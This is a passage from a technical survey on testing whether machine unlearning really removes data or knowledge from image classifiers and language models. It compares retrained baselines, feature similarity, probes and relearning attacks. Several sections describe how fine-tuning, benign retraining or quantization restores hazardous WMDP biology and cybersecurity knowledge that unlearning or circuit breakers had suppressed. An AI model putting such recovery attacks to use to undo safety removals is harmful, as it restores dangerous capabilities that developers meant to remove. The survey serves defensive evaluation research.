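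This attack works however thoroughly the procedure removes the data. A deterministic procedure could always produce a model in the middle of the reference distribution and still fail. Computational unlearning therefore requires more than removing the forget set's influence. The difficulty with training recipes also applies here, since a developer who really had retrained with batches of 256 would fail the test if an attacker could recognise models trained that way.

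### Measuring the size of the difference

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the number of models, so some researchers report a distance instead. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, introduced one called the KL divergence of margins. The margin is the network's score for the correct label compared with its scores for all the others, which is the same quantity that U-LiRA uses. For each picture, the tester collects the margins of many unlearned models and many retrained ones, and calculates the KL divergence between the two distributions. If both are normal, it is

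KL = ln(σ_r/σ_u) + [σ_u² + (μ_u − μ_r)²]/(2σ_r²) − 1/2,

where u stands for unlearned models and r for retrained ones.

In the earlier invented example for U-LiRA, unlearned models were off by two standard deviations on both pictures, in opposite directions. The divergence is 2 for each picture, so the errors do not cancel. The tester can calculate the same number for retained and unseen pictures to detect damage outside the forget set.

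Georgiev and colleagues used the measure to evaluate datamodel matching. This procedure first predicts what a retrained model would output on each picture, using a statistical model of how the training examples affect the outputs. It then trains the original model to give those outputs. On their measure, datamodel matching came closer to retraining than existing procedures did. With ordinary gradient methods, different forget-set pictures reached the retrained models' margins at different times. By the time the slowest pictures reached them, others had moved past them, so no single stopping point suited every picture.

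In practice, the measured divergence is never exactly zero, even between two groups of retrained models. If the tester fits a normal distribution to each group, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.27 with ten models per group and 0.02 with a hundred. Unlearned models that are off by half a standard deviation have a true divergence of 0.125, so a tester with ten models per group could not reliably detect the error. The tester can find the right baseline by splitting the retrained models in half and comparing the halves.

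For language models, *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* proposes a distance called FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence). The tester generates answers from the unlearned model and from a retrained one, then compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. FADE therefore covers what the models tend to write, whereas TOFU's truth ratio depends on a few answers that the benchmark's designers wrote in advance.

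On TOFU and on a benchmark for image generators, unlearning procedures with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures did not match the retrained model on FADE. Many produced models further from it than the original model was before unlearning. Such a result would count against the developer in the three-sample test, but a test of forget accuracy alone could miss it.

FADE samples many outputs, but it compares only two models at a time. Interpreting a large distance requires knowing how much retrained models with different seeds differ from each other. In this study, they were similar enough that a much larger gap was informative. An average over generated answers can still miss rare ones. If an unlearned model reproduces a deleted passage once in 10,000 answers, and a retrained model does so a million times less often, the passage adds only about 0.0014 to the average log ratio.

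### Trying the test on retrained models

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, checked a population test on models that had certainly never been trained on the forget set. Their task is re-identification, which means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Their system, MoME, has a core that receives no training updates from the people to be deleted, and a separate branch that learns from everyone. The developer fulfils a deletion request by switching the branch off, so the developer must know whom to delete before training starts.

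To check the core, Chen and colleagues rank its loss on each deleted picture among the losses of models that never trained on it. A model that retains information about the pictures should have unusually low losses and therefore low ranks. For each model and each deleted person, they average the ranks over that person's pictures and convert the average to a standardised score. If the ranks of a person's pictures were independent, these scores would have a standard deviation of 1.

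The scores for five retrained models and 376 deleted people (1,880 combinations) had a standard deviation of 2.68. The textbook threshold should have produced any false alarms only 5% of the time, but 137 scores exceeded it. A permutation test that shuffled the models separately for each picture also rejected the retrained models, with p at most 0.005. Without this check, either method would have led to the false conclusion that the retrained models contained information about people absent from their training data.

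The ranks were not independent because pictures of one person are similar. A retrained model that happens to do well on one of them tends to do well on the rest. With about 17 pictures per person, a correlation of roughly 0.4 between their ranks would be enough to raise the standard deviation from 1 to 2.68. Shuffling pictures individually removes this correlation and makes chance differences look much rarer than they are.

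Chen and colleagues therefore judge the core against the spread of the retrained models. The core models had a standard deviation of 3.15, with 220 scores above the threshold, which is not far from the results for the retrained models. The method can detect a model that has kept the data. When the researchers switched the branch on and ranked the result against the core models, the average score moved from 0 to 5.59 and 1,520 of the 1,880 scores exceeded the threshold.

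To measure how small a violation the method could detect, Chen and colleagues also secretly trained some models on a few of the people the models were supposed to exclude. The deletion request named 676 people. When the model had kept 14 of them (2%), the average rank over all the deleted pictures was not unusual, but sorting the people by each person's average rank put all 14 among the first 15. The overall average was unusual only when the model had kept 34 people (5%), which lowered it to 0.021, or 2.6 standard deviations, below its expected value.

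That sensitivity depends on how similar the comparison models are. The average rank of the clean models in this experiment had a standard deviation of 0.008. For the models retrained from scratch in the main experiment, the standard deviation was 0.085, so the same shift of 0.021 would be a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to notice. Retraining on few pictures is unstable, and the more the retrained models vary, the more an unlearned model can keep without being detected.

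Five retrained models were enough to expose an error as large as this one, but confirming that a test works as intended takes many more. Even with 100 independent retrained models, a correct test at the 5% level will usually produce anywhere from one to ten false alarms.

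## Comparing internal representations

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called features, and its last layer then calculates a score for each class from them. Someone who has the weights can read the features or attach a new last layer to them. If the features still separate the forgotten pictures from the rest, a new last layer may be enough to let the model recognize the forgotten class again.

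### Equal outputs from different features

Let h(x) be the features of picture x and W the weights of the last layer, so that the class scores are Wh(x). Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two networks can have identical outputs and different features. Take a non-zero vector z for which Wz = 0, and add it to the features of every picture in the forget set. The scores do not change, because

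W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x).

There are usually many possible choices for such a vector. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores. If z is long enough, a single cut-off along its direction separates the whole forget set from the other examples.

The proof shows only that such networks exist, but they are also easy to make. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) trained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. The resulting network had exactly the same features as the original, yet compared with five published unlearning procedures, it came closest to retraining under a membership attack and second closest in its output probabilities.

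In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) reached 0% forget accuracy on three datasets just by fine-tuning the last layer on retained images. On the CIFAR-10 forget set, their membership attack had a success rate of 0.37 against retrained models and 0.00 against the fine-tuned ones. A careless tester could mistake the lower rate for better unlearning.

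Full unlearning procedures often do something similar. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around an average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that, in an idealised network with fixed features, gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's weights to point directly away from its average. The network then never chooses that class, although the cluster is still there. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the weights and the average had moved out of alignment for the forgotten class but stayed aligned for the others.

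### Centered kernel alignment

Features are as hard to compare unit by unit as weights are, because the same unit can have a different position in each network. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how each network relates pictures to one another. Let X be a table of the first network's features, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

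CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar the first network's features are for two pictures. CKA is close to 1 if the same pairs of pictures have similar features in both networks, and close to 0 if the similarities in one network are unrelated to those in the other.

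Reordering the units multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, for which PPᵀ is the identity. The similarities stay the same:

(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Permutation symmetry therefore has no effect on CKA. The same argument covers rotations of the feature space, and multiplying all the features by the same number cancels out of the ratio. Rescaling individual units can change CKA. For the two-unit network from the section on weights, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), CKA between the original and the swapped copy is 1. Multiplying the first unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the function unchanged but lowers CKA with the original to 0.80.

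Centring can also hide a real difference. In the proof by Yong and colleagues, every picture in the forget set moves by the same vector z. Subtracting the averages removes that shift, so CKA on the forget set alone would be exactly 1. A tester can catch such a shift by calculating CKA on forgotten and retained pictures together, or by also comparing the average features.

### Linear probes and their baseline

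A linear probe tests more directly whether the features still separate the forgotten class from the others. The tester freezes the features and trains a new last layer on all the data, including correctly labelled pictures of the forgotten class. The tester then measures how many pictures of that class the new layer recognises.

A probe can score highly on a network that never saw the forgotten class, because the probe itself is trained on that class. Features learned from birds, ships and trucks may be enough to separate airplanes. When Gao and colleagues retrained networks without one CIFAR-10 class, probes on those networks recognised 77.4% of its test pictures on average. With one class of CIFAR-100 removed, probes scored 85.2% on the retrained networks and 75.0% on the original, so a test that treated a high score as proof of leftover data would have flagged the retrained networks instead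 of the original.

The CIFAR-100 averages cover only five forgotten classes, and scores varied a lot between classes, so the ten-point gap is imprecise. A probe's score can also rise if it labels too many pictures as the forgotten class, so testers should count its false positives as well.

The right baseline is the score of the same probe on retrained models, and it does not carry over from one study to another. These are probe scores for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, all with ResNet-18:

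| Study | Original | Retrained | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 94.0% | 77.4% | 74.8% |
| Seo and colleagues | 92.9% | 65.4% | 74.7% |
| Yong and colleagues | 98.2% | 45.1% | 46.0% |

SCRUB's score of about 75% is slightly below retraining in one study and nine points above it in another. The studies differ in their training recipes, probes and forgotten classes. Yong and colleagues also scored their probes on the forget set, while the other two studies used test images.

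Giving the probe less data may make the test more informative, because with few labelled pictures the probe probably depends more on the features already grouping the class together. Jeon and colleagues trained new last layers on a random 2% of the data. The retrained model reached no more than 41% on the forgotten class, while three unlearned models exceeded 82%. This is good evidence that these unlearning procedures left more information about the class in the features than retraining would, although the comparison used only one retrained model.

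### Ten retrained models as the yardstick

CKA also needs a baseline, since two retrained models do not score 1 when compared with each other. Yong and colleagues measured this baseline by removing the airplane class from CIFAR-10 and retraining a ResNet-18 ten times with different seeds. The ten runs took just under an hour on one graphics processor. They used an eleventh retrained model as a control.

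The researchers compared the features just before the last layer. The interval for CKA between retrained models was 0.777 to 0.836 on the forget set and 0.914 to 0.936 on the retain set. The ten retrained models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model belongs to nine of them, so the researchers resampled models instead of pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew models at random from the ten, allowing repeats, built an interval from the pairs drawn, and checked whether the tested model fell outside it. They reported a detected difference if the model fell outside at least 95% of the intervals, no signature if it fell outside at most 5%, and an inconclusive result otherwise.

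The table gives the average CKA between each model and the ten retrained ones. Boundary Shrink moves the borders between classes. POUR-P and POUR-D are two versions of a procedure designed to change the features. Amnesiac usually means briefly training the model further with wrong labels on the forget set.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
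| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
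| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

On the forget set, SSD moved the feature score only about a tenth of the way from the original model's to the control's. SCRUB left the model further from retraining than it started. Every procedure's score on this measure fell outside all 10,000 intervals.

That 100% is not a significance level, because ranking one candidate against ten retrained models cannot give a p-value below 1/11, and resampling the same ten adds no information about what another retrained model might look like. The size of the gaps is more convincing. SCRUB is 0.26 below an interval that is 0.06 wide, and POUR-D, the closest procedure, is 0.15 below it.

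The interval may be narrower than it would be for training from scratch, because the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Retrained models that start from the same checkpoint tend to be more alike, as Tang and colleagues found when comparing weights. Most of these procedures would still fall outside a somewhat wider interval.

Yong and colleagues used four other measures. They calculated how unlearning and retraining had each changed the original model's average features, and took the cosine of the angle between the two changes, once for the forget set and once for the retain set. They then split the forget-set features into a part along the direction of the retraining change and a part at right angles to it, and calculated CKA for each.

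The control showed no signature on five of the six measures. It was inconclusive on the cosine for the forget set, where it fell outside 18% of the intervals. The unlearning procedures showed differences on all six measures, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on the two retain-set measures. Leaving out each of the ten reference models in turn would provide ten more controls without further training.

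For the retain set, the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 between retrained models, but was −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for SSD. The original and retrained models all learned from this set, so their average features may scatter independently around a common point. If they do, the expected cosine between two retrained models is about 0.5, because both changes are measured from the same original model. A procedure that barely changed the retained features would not be expected to shift them in the same direction as retraining, so its cosine could easily be near zero. A procedure can therefore fail this test because it left the retained features undisturbed.

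The conclusion also depends on the layer and the similarity measure. In the first three of the four layers that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, so comparing those layers could hardly show what unlearning had changed. With SVCCA, an older measure, the unlearned models looked closer to retrained ones. The researchers found similar mismatches on larger datasets, in a larger ResNet and in a vision transformer, but they used one retrained model in each of those settings and treat the results as qualitative.

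### Unlike a retrained model, or still containing the class

CKA measures how similar a model's features are to a retrained model's, so both leftover knowledge and damage to the model lower the score. UNSIR has the lowest score in the table, and its network classified only 27.6% of the retained pictures correctly. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores higher than SCRUB and far higher than Amnesiac. CKA therefore cannot rank models by how much of the forgotten class they still contain.

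To test that more directly, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five pictures of airplanes and counted the epochs (passes over the pictures) each model needed to recognise at least 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
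| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

Most of the retrained models also "recovered" a class they had never learned, so recovery alone is no evidence that an unlearned model had kept anything. SSD's speed is evidence, because all three of its runs recovered the class before any retrained model did. If the runs were independent and SSD had no advantage, the chance of this would be 1 in 286. SSD also kept much more of its accuracy on the other classes, so it did not recover faster just by labeling everything an airplane.

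SCRUB probably recovered by learning to label every picture "airplane", which gets all the airplanes right. When it passed the 90% mark, it classified none of the test pictures from the retained classes correctly. Its recovery in four or five epochs is therefore weak evidence about what it had remembered. On the probe it scored less than one point above the retrained model, so the evidence that SCRUB differs from retraining is much stronger than the evidence that it kept the class.

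The attack never recovered the class from the Amnesiac model within the time allowed, although the model's CKA of 0.087 was far outside the retrained models' interval. The procedure had drastically changed the airplane features, but not in the way that retraining would. The failed attack also doesn't prove that the class was gone. The probe recognised 74.7% of the airplanes from the same model's features, compared with 45.1% for the retrained model. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled airplanes, while the attacker had only five, so the class may have remained separable without being easy to recover from a few examples.

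For the data claim, a CKA score far outside the retrained models' range counts against a match with the reference distribution, whether the cause is leftover knowledge or damage. To argue that a model still contains the class, a tester needs a probe or relearning test on which the model clearly outperforms retrained models.

### Other measures of what remains

Jeon and colleagues propose the information difference index (IDI), which covers many layers at once. They label each picture 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if not, and estimate the mutual information between that label and the features at each layer. Mutual information measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. For the estimate, they train an extra network to match features with the right label. If I_ℓ is the estimate at layer ℓ, the index is

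IDI = Σ[I_ℓ(unlearned) − I_ℓ(retrained)] / Σ[I_ℓ(original) − I_ℓ(retrained)].

An IDI of 0 means that the features contain as much information about the forget set as the retrained model's features do, and 1 means they contain as much as the original model's. A negative value means they contain less than the retrained model's. The network with only a new last layer scores 1 because the features that IDI examines have not changed.

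Subtracting the retrained model's information deals with the problem that affects probes, but IDI uses a single retrained model, so the score can change with the retraining seed. Suppose the estimates add up to 10 for the original model, 5 for the unlearned one and 4 for the retrained one. IDI is then 1/6, or 0.17. If retraining with another seed gave a total of 5, the same unlearned model would score 0, and with a total of 3 it would score 0.29.

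Seo and colleagues compare models by dimensional alignment, which measures how far the forget-set features lie within the main directions of the retain-set features. When a network has never seen a class, the features of pictures from that class scatter among those of the classes they resemble. Training on the class gathers them into their own cluster. On CIFAR-10, dimensional alignment averaged 0.34 for original models and 0.79 for retrained ones.

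Their own unlearning procedure also scored 0.79, but it was trained to raise this measure, so the match is weak evidence. Its probe score of 66.4%, against 65.4% for retraining, is better evidence because the procedure did not optimise it. Each of the five runs removed a different class, so the spread between runs mixes the effects of seed and class. The same is true of the results by Gao and colleagues, who retrained separate models for each choice of forgotten classes.

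*Are We Truly Forgetting?* applies CKA on a larger scale. It removes 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and uses one retrained model as the reference. The features of every unlearned model were more similar to those of the original model than to those of the retrained one. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn (which applies random labels but changes only the weights most important for the forget set) left features that resembled neither model's closely, which suggests that these methods damaged the network.

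An unlearned model may be closer to the original than to a retrained model even if unlearning succeeded, because it inherits the effects of the original model's seed. Suppose that retrained models have a CKA of 0.8 with one another, and that an unlearned model has a CKA of 0.9 with the original and 0.8 with each retrained model. The unlearned model is then as close to the retrained models as they are to each other, even though it is closer to the original. The study used only one retrained model, so its results do not rule out this possibility for the procedures that left the features largely intact.

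The paper also notes that removing random classes may be too easy a test, because the remaining classes can teach similar features. It therefore adds a harder version, in which the forgotten classes resemble those in a second dataset, such as a collection of bird photographs. The tester then checks how well the model's features classify pictures in that dataset, using the labels of each picture's five nearest neighbours. The unlearned model should still match the retrained one, but the retrained model's features should now differ more from the original's, which makes the difference easier to detect.

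Gao and colleagues try to remove more from the features than retraining does. During unlearning, they repeatedly rebuild the last layer from the average features of each class, so a procedure cannot succeed just by changing that layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR with this change had a probe score of 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for retraining. They say their modified procedures consistently score below retraining, but random labels and SalUn scored 85.7% and 84.7% on the same test.

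The 31.2% figure is a mismatch for a data claim, like the 5% score in the first section's example. It is still progress towards keeping a promise that nobody can use the features to recognise the class, though the modified UNSIR network recognised 12.9% of the forgotten class even without a probe.

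## Teaching the material again: tests of removed knowledge and capabilities

A relearning test trains an unlearned model briefly on some of the removed material and measures how much of the rest returns. It can reveal knowledge that the model has kept but no longer shows in its answers. Anyone can download a public model's weights and do the same, so for these models the test imitates a real attack. But if the new training data contain the facts being tested, even a model that never knew them will learn them, so correct answers are not evidence that the unlearned model had kept them.

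### Facts that do not teach one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated stored knowledge from new learning by using independent facts. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
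3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose the facts are the birth years of 100 people with randomly generated names. Learning 80 of the years doesn't help anyone guess the other 20. If training the model on the 80 also brings back the other 20, the model must still have stored them.

Deeb and Roger also define removal without using a retrained model. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after training and unlearning. The procedure has removed the answer if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero. This means that the distribution of unlearned weights would have been the same if the true answer had been 1949, although individual models can still differ because training is random. High accuracy on V proves that information remains, but low accuracy does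 not prove removal, because a different attack might still recover the information.

They tested Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation. The procedures were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

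For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every procedure, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. However, even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, guessing gives a rate of 25/65, or 38%. A rate of 88% then means a score of 57%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

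The random birthdays provided a control. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. The six points above random guessing are probably luck, since the attack keeps the best result from several learning rates, each tested on a few hundred answers. Without this control, a tester could have mistaken those points for leftover knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find hidden facts. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They warn that a procedure hiding each fact in a different part of the network might still pass the test.

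The birthdays were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. With GradDiff and wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to the rate the control would have if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore overstate how durable unlearning is, though this result comes from only one dataset.

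### What newer procedures achieve

Later work used the same design to look for unlearning methods that withstand retraining. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that earlier methods failed because they damaged parts of the network that many facts share. In their example, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also weakened the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. Training on any similar facts can repair the shared parts and restore the "forgotten" fact.

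In 50 runs from one study, unlearning done before the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while later unlearning was usually reversible. The study's unlearning procedure, CIR, removes the most common directions from the activations and gradients before calculating each weight update, so that the update affects mainly what is specific to the fact being unlearned.

They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as the best older procedure. A ratio like this is unstable when the older procedure barely reduced accuracy. The evaluation sets were also small. The biology set was a fifth of 112 questions, or about 22, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about nine points unless they averaged over several splits.

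In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined CIR with MCU, a method that keeps the unlearning loss from acting on the directions in which the model's activations vary most. They used Llama-3.1-8B and three sets of facts: hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from WMDP, hazardous biology knowledge from WMDP, and the years of twentieth-century events. The table gives accuracy on V before and after training on T. "Breaking" pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values.

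| Procedure | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 33.0 → 64.3% |
| Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 32.7 → 39.4% |
| Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

RMU's effect was largely temporary, as it had been in 2024. The best new combination barely reduced general knowledge, and the model regained only a few points when retrained. Adding MCU also reduced recovery in two other model families.

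These results also show that a tester cannot infer from low damage alone that a removal will last. Breaking + CIR raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.1%, yet 17 points of cybersecurity accuracy came back. This does not directly contradict Sondej and Yang's rule, because they measured damage on different text.

Ranking unlearning procedures by how much their scores rise during the attack can also give the wrong order. On cybersecurity, the score for RMU with CIR and MCU rose by 11.6 points, to 43.3%, while the score for Breaking + CIR rose by 17.0 points, to 37.2%. RMU with CIR and MCU had removed less before the attack. A procedure that removed nothing would leave nothing to recover, so testers need to report the final score as well as the gain.

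The theory that Xiao and colleagues offer also implies that the result depends on how long the attack lasts. In a simplified linear model, the share of a change that relearning reverses after t steps is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance of the model's activations in the direction of the change and c is a constant. If 100 steps reverse 95% of a change in one direction, they reverse only 3% of a change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, 10,000 steps would reverse 95% of that change too. Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument that the attacker's gradients in such directions tend to cancel, so full recovery may never come. Either way, a failed attack of 100 steps is weak evidence about an attack of 10,000.

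### Learning speed needs a baseline

Many relearning tests use the forget set itself instead of independent facts. For example, a model unlearned with the procedure introduced in *BLADE* (2026) lost much of its apparent forgetting after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, in a test with one seed. The forget set contains the answers, so a retrained model would also learn some of them from this fine-tuning. The test therefore needs to measure whether the unlearned model learns them faster than the retrained one.

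Suppose an unlearned model needs 40 fine-tuning steps to answer half the questions, and ten retrained models need between 70 and 130. The unlearned model is faster than all ten, which would happen with probability 1/11 if it came from the reference distribution. With only one retrained model that needed 70 steps, the tester could not tell whether 40 was unusual. The order of the fine-tuning data also affects learning speed, so the tester should repeat the attack on each model. Repeating it on only one retrained model shows how much the attack varies, but not how much retrained models differ. In the image experiments by Yong and colleagues, most retrained models also learned the missing class, and only the difference in speed was informative.

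Some studies of language models compare unlearned models with retrained ones in this test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on the TOFU forget set after unlearning. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered quickly, those unlearned with the paper's own method recovered more slowly, and the retrained model was the slowest to learn. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), each model unlearned a tenth of the data and then trained on a random tenth of what it had unlearned. The study measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from its first few words. Extraction strength stayed low throughout for a model trained only on retained data, and a version of NPO with a different update rule stayed close to that model.

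The result of a retraining test can depend on the data used. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some models recovered little of the forgotten content when the attacker trained only on retained data, but most of it when the attacker also had forget-set examples. Paraphrases of those examples were much less effective. A developer who tests only with retained data may therefore call the unlearning durable when an attacker with forget-set examples could easily undo it.

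Slow relearning can also be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 points in the model unlearned with RMU and by 30 points in one unlearned with a variant of RMU, while some other models recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. To distinguish damage from careful removal, a tester should also check how fast the model learns unrelated material.

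### The same answers, but faster relearning

A model can match a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn the removed material much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with 100-million-parameter language models. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models nearly agreed.

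Next they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one at every learning rate they tried. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model. The outputs of the two copies were nearly the same, so the difference in learning speed must come from their starting weights. They found the same pattern in models trained on addition and subtraction, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills.

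Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had been unlearned by ordinary methods, so they didn't need a retrained model to copy. The new network learned the unlearned model's remaining abilities but was much slower to relearn the forgotten ones, in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the first unlearning had worked. For example, the unlearning method RMU produced a poor arithmetic model, and distilling it gave less protection against relearning.

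A cheaper version starts the copy from damaged weights instead of random ones:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α controls how much of the old model remains. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, and at α = β = 1 they are entirely random. To score the result, Lee and colleagues measured how far performance on the forgotten task after relearning had moved from that of the ordinary unlearned model to that of the model trained on filtered data. Over five seeds, larger values of α gave more protection but needed more computation. The strongest setting matched filtered training for 60 to 80% of its cost.

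The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the method slowed relearning of WMDP material in tests with four seeds and seven kinds of attack. But general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other procedures offered a similar balance of protection and performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

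### Models that never saw the material

Researchers can rarely pretrain a second large model without the material in question to measure how fast it learns that material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For others, they removed documents related to biological threats using a list of keywords, in some cases followed by a classifier. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, including some harmless text that they accepted losing to avoid missing relevant documents. General abilities did not decline.

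The researchers then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of the safeguards they compared was circuit breaking, which scrambles an ordinary model's internal response to harmful text.

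The attack text in this experiment can teach the subject directly, so the experiment does not use independent facts. It is still useful because the filtered models provide a baseline for how fast a model learns the subject from that text. If a model with a safeguard recovers its score much sooner than the filtered models do, it probably still had the knowledge. The published spread comes from four attacks on each model, so it does not measure how learning speed varies across pretraining seeds.

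O'Brien and colleagues' work on the questions also shows why a model never exposed to the material need not score 25% on a test with four options. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full WMDP biology test. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also scored each answer separately instead of offering a choice. Xiao and colleagues used a different, filtered set of questions, but the 26.4% that Breaking + CIR + MCU scored on biology could still be below what a model without the hazardous knowledge would score. A score that low would support a claim that the knowledge is gone, but it would count against a claim that the model matches one never trained on the data.

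### Recovery after harmless changes

Developers and users often change a model after release for ordinary reasons. If fine-tuning on unrelated text restores forgotten facts, the new data cannot have taught them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the same fine-tuning should not make a model retrained without those facts produce them.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, instead of text about biological threats. The model with circuit breaking soon regained its knowledge of these threats, but scores did not change for the filtered models, which had never learned the material. Since the articles did not teach them this material, the circuit-breaking model must have kept it.

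Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested the unlearning of facts about celebrities in two language models, each with 3 billion parameters. After unlearning, accuracy on these facts was 0%. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions and their answers. With existing unlearning procedures, accuracy rose to 14–33% on Llama and 18–64% on Qwen.

Much of that increase could be guessing. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, which they treat as chance, so they seem to have tested only questions that each model then got wrong. A model that knows nothing would get about a third of those questions right by guessing again. None of the Llama scores is clearly above that level. The 64% on Qwen after gradient ascent is better evidence that knowledge returned. So are scores of up to 76% after training on 30% of the forget set and testing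 on the rest, provided the facts were independent.

Quantization can bring removed material back even though it involves no training. It stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. A common 4-bit scheme rounds every weight in a row to a multiple of one-seventh of the row's largest weight, so a weight can shift by up to 7% of the largest one. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so any knowledge it restores was already in the model.

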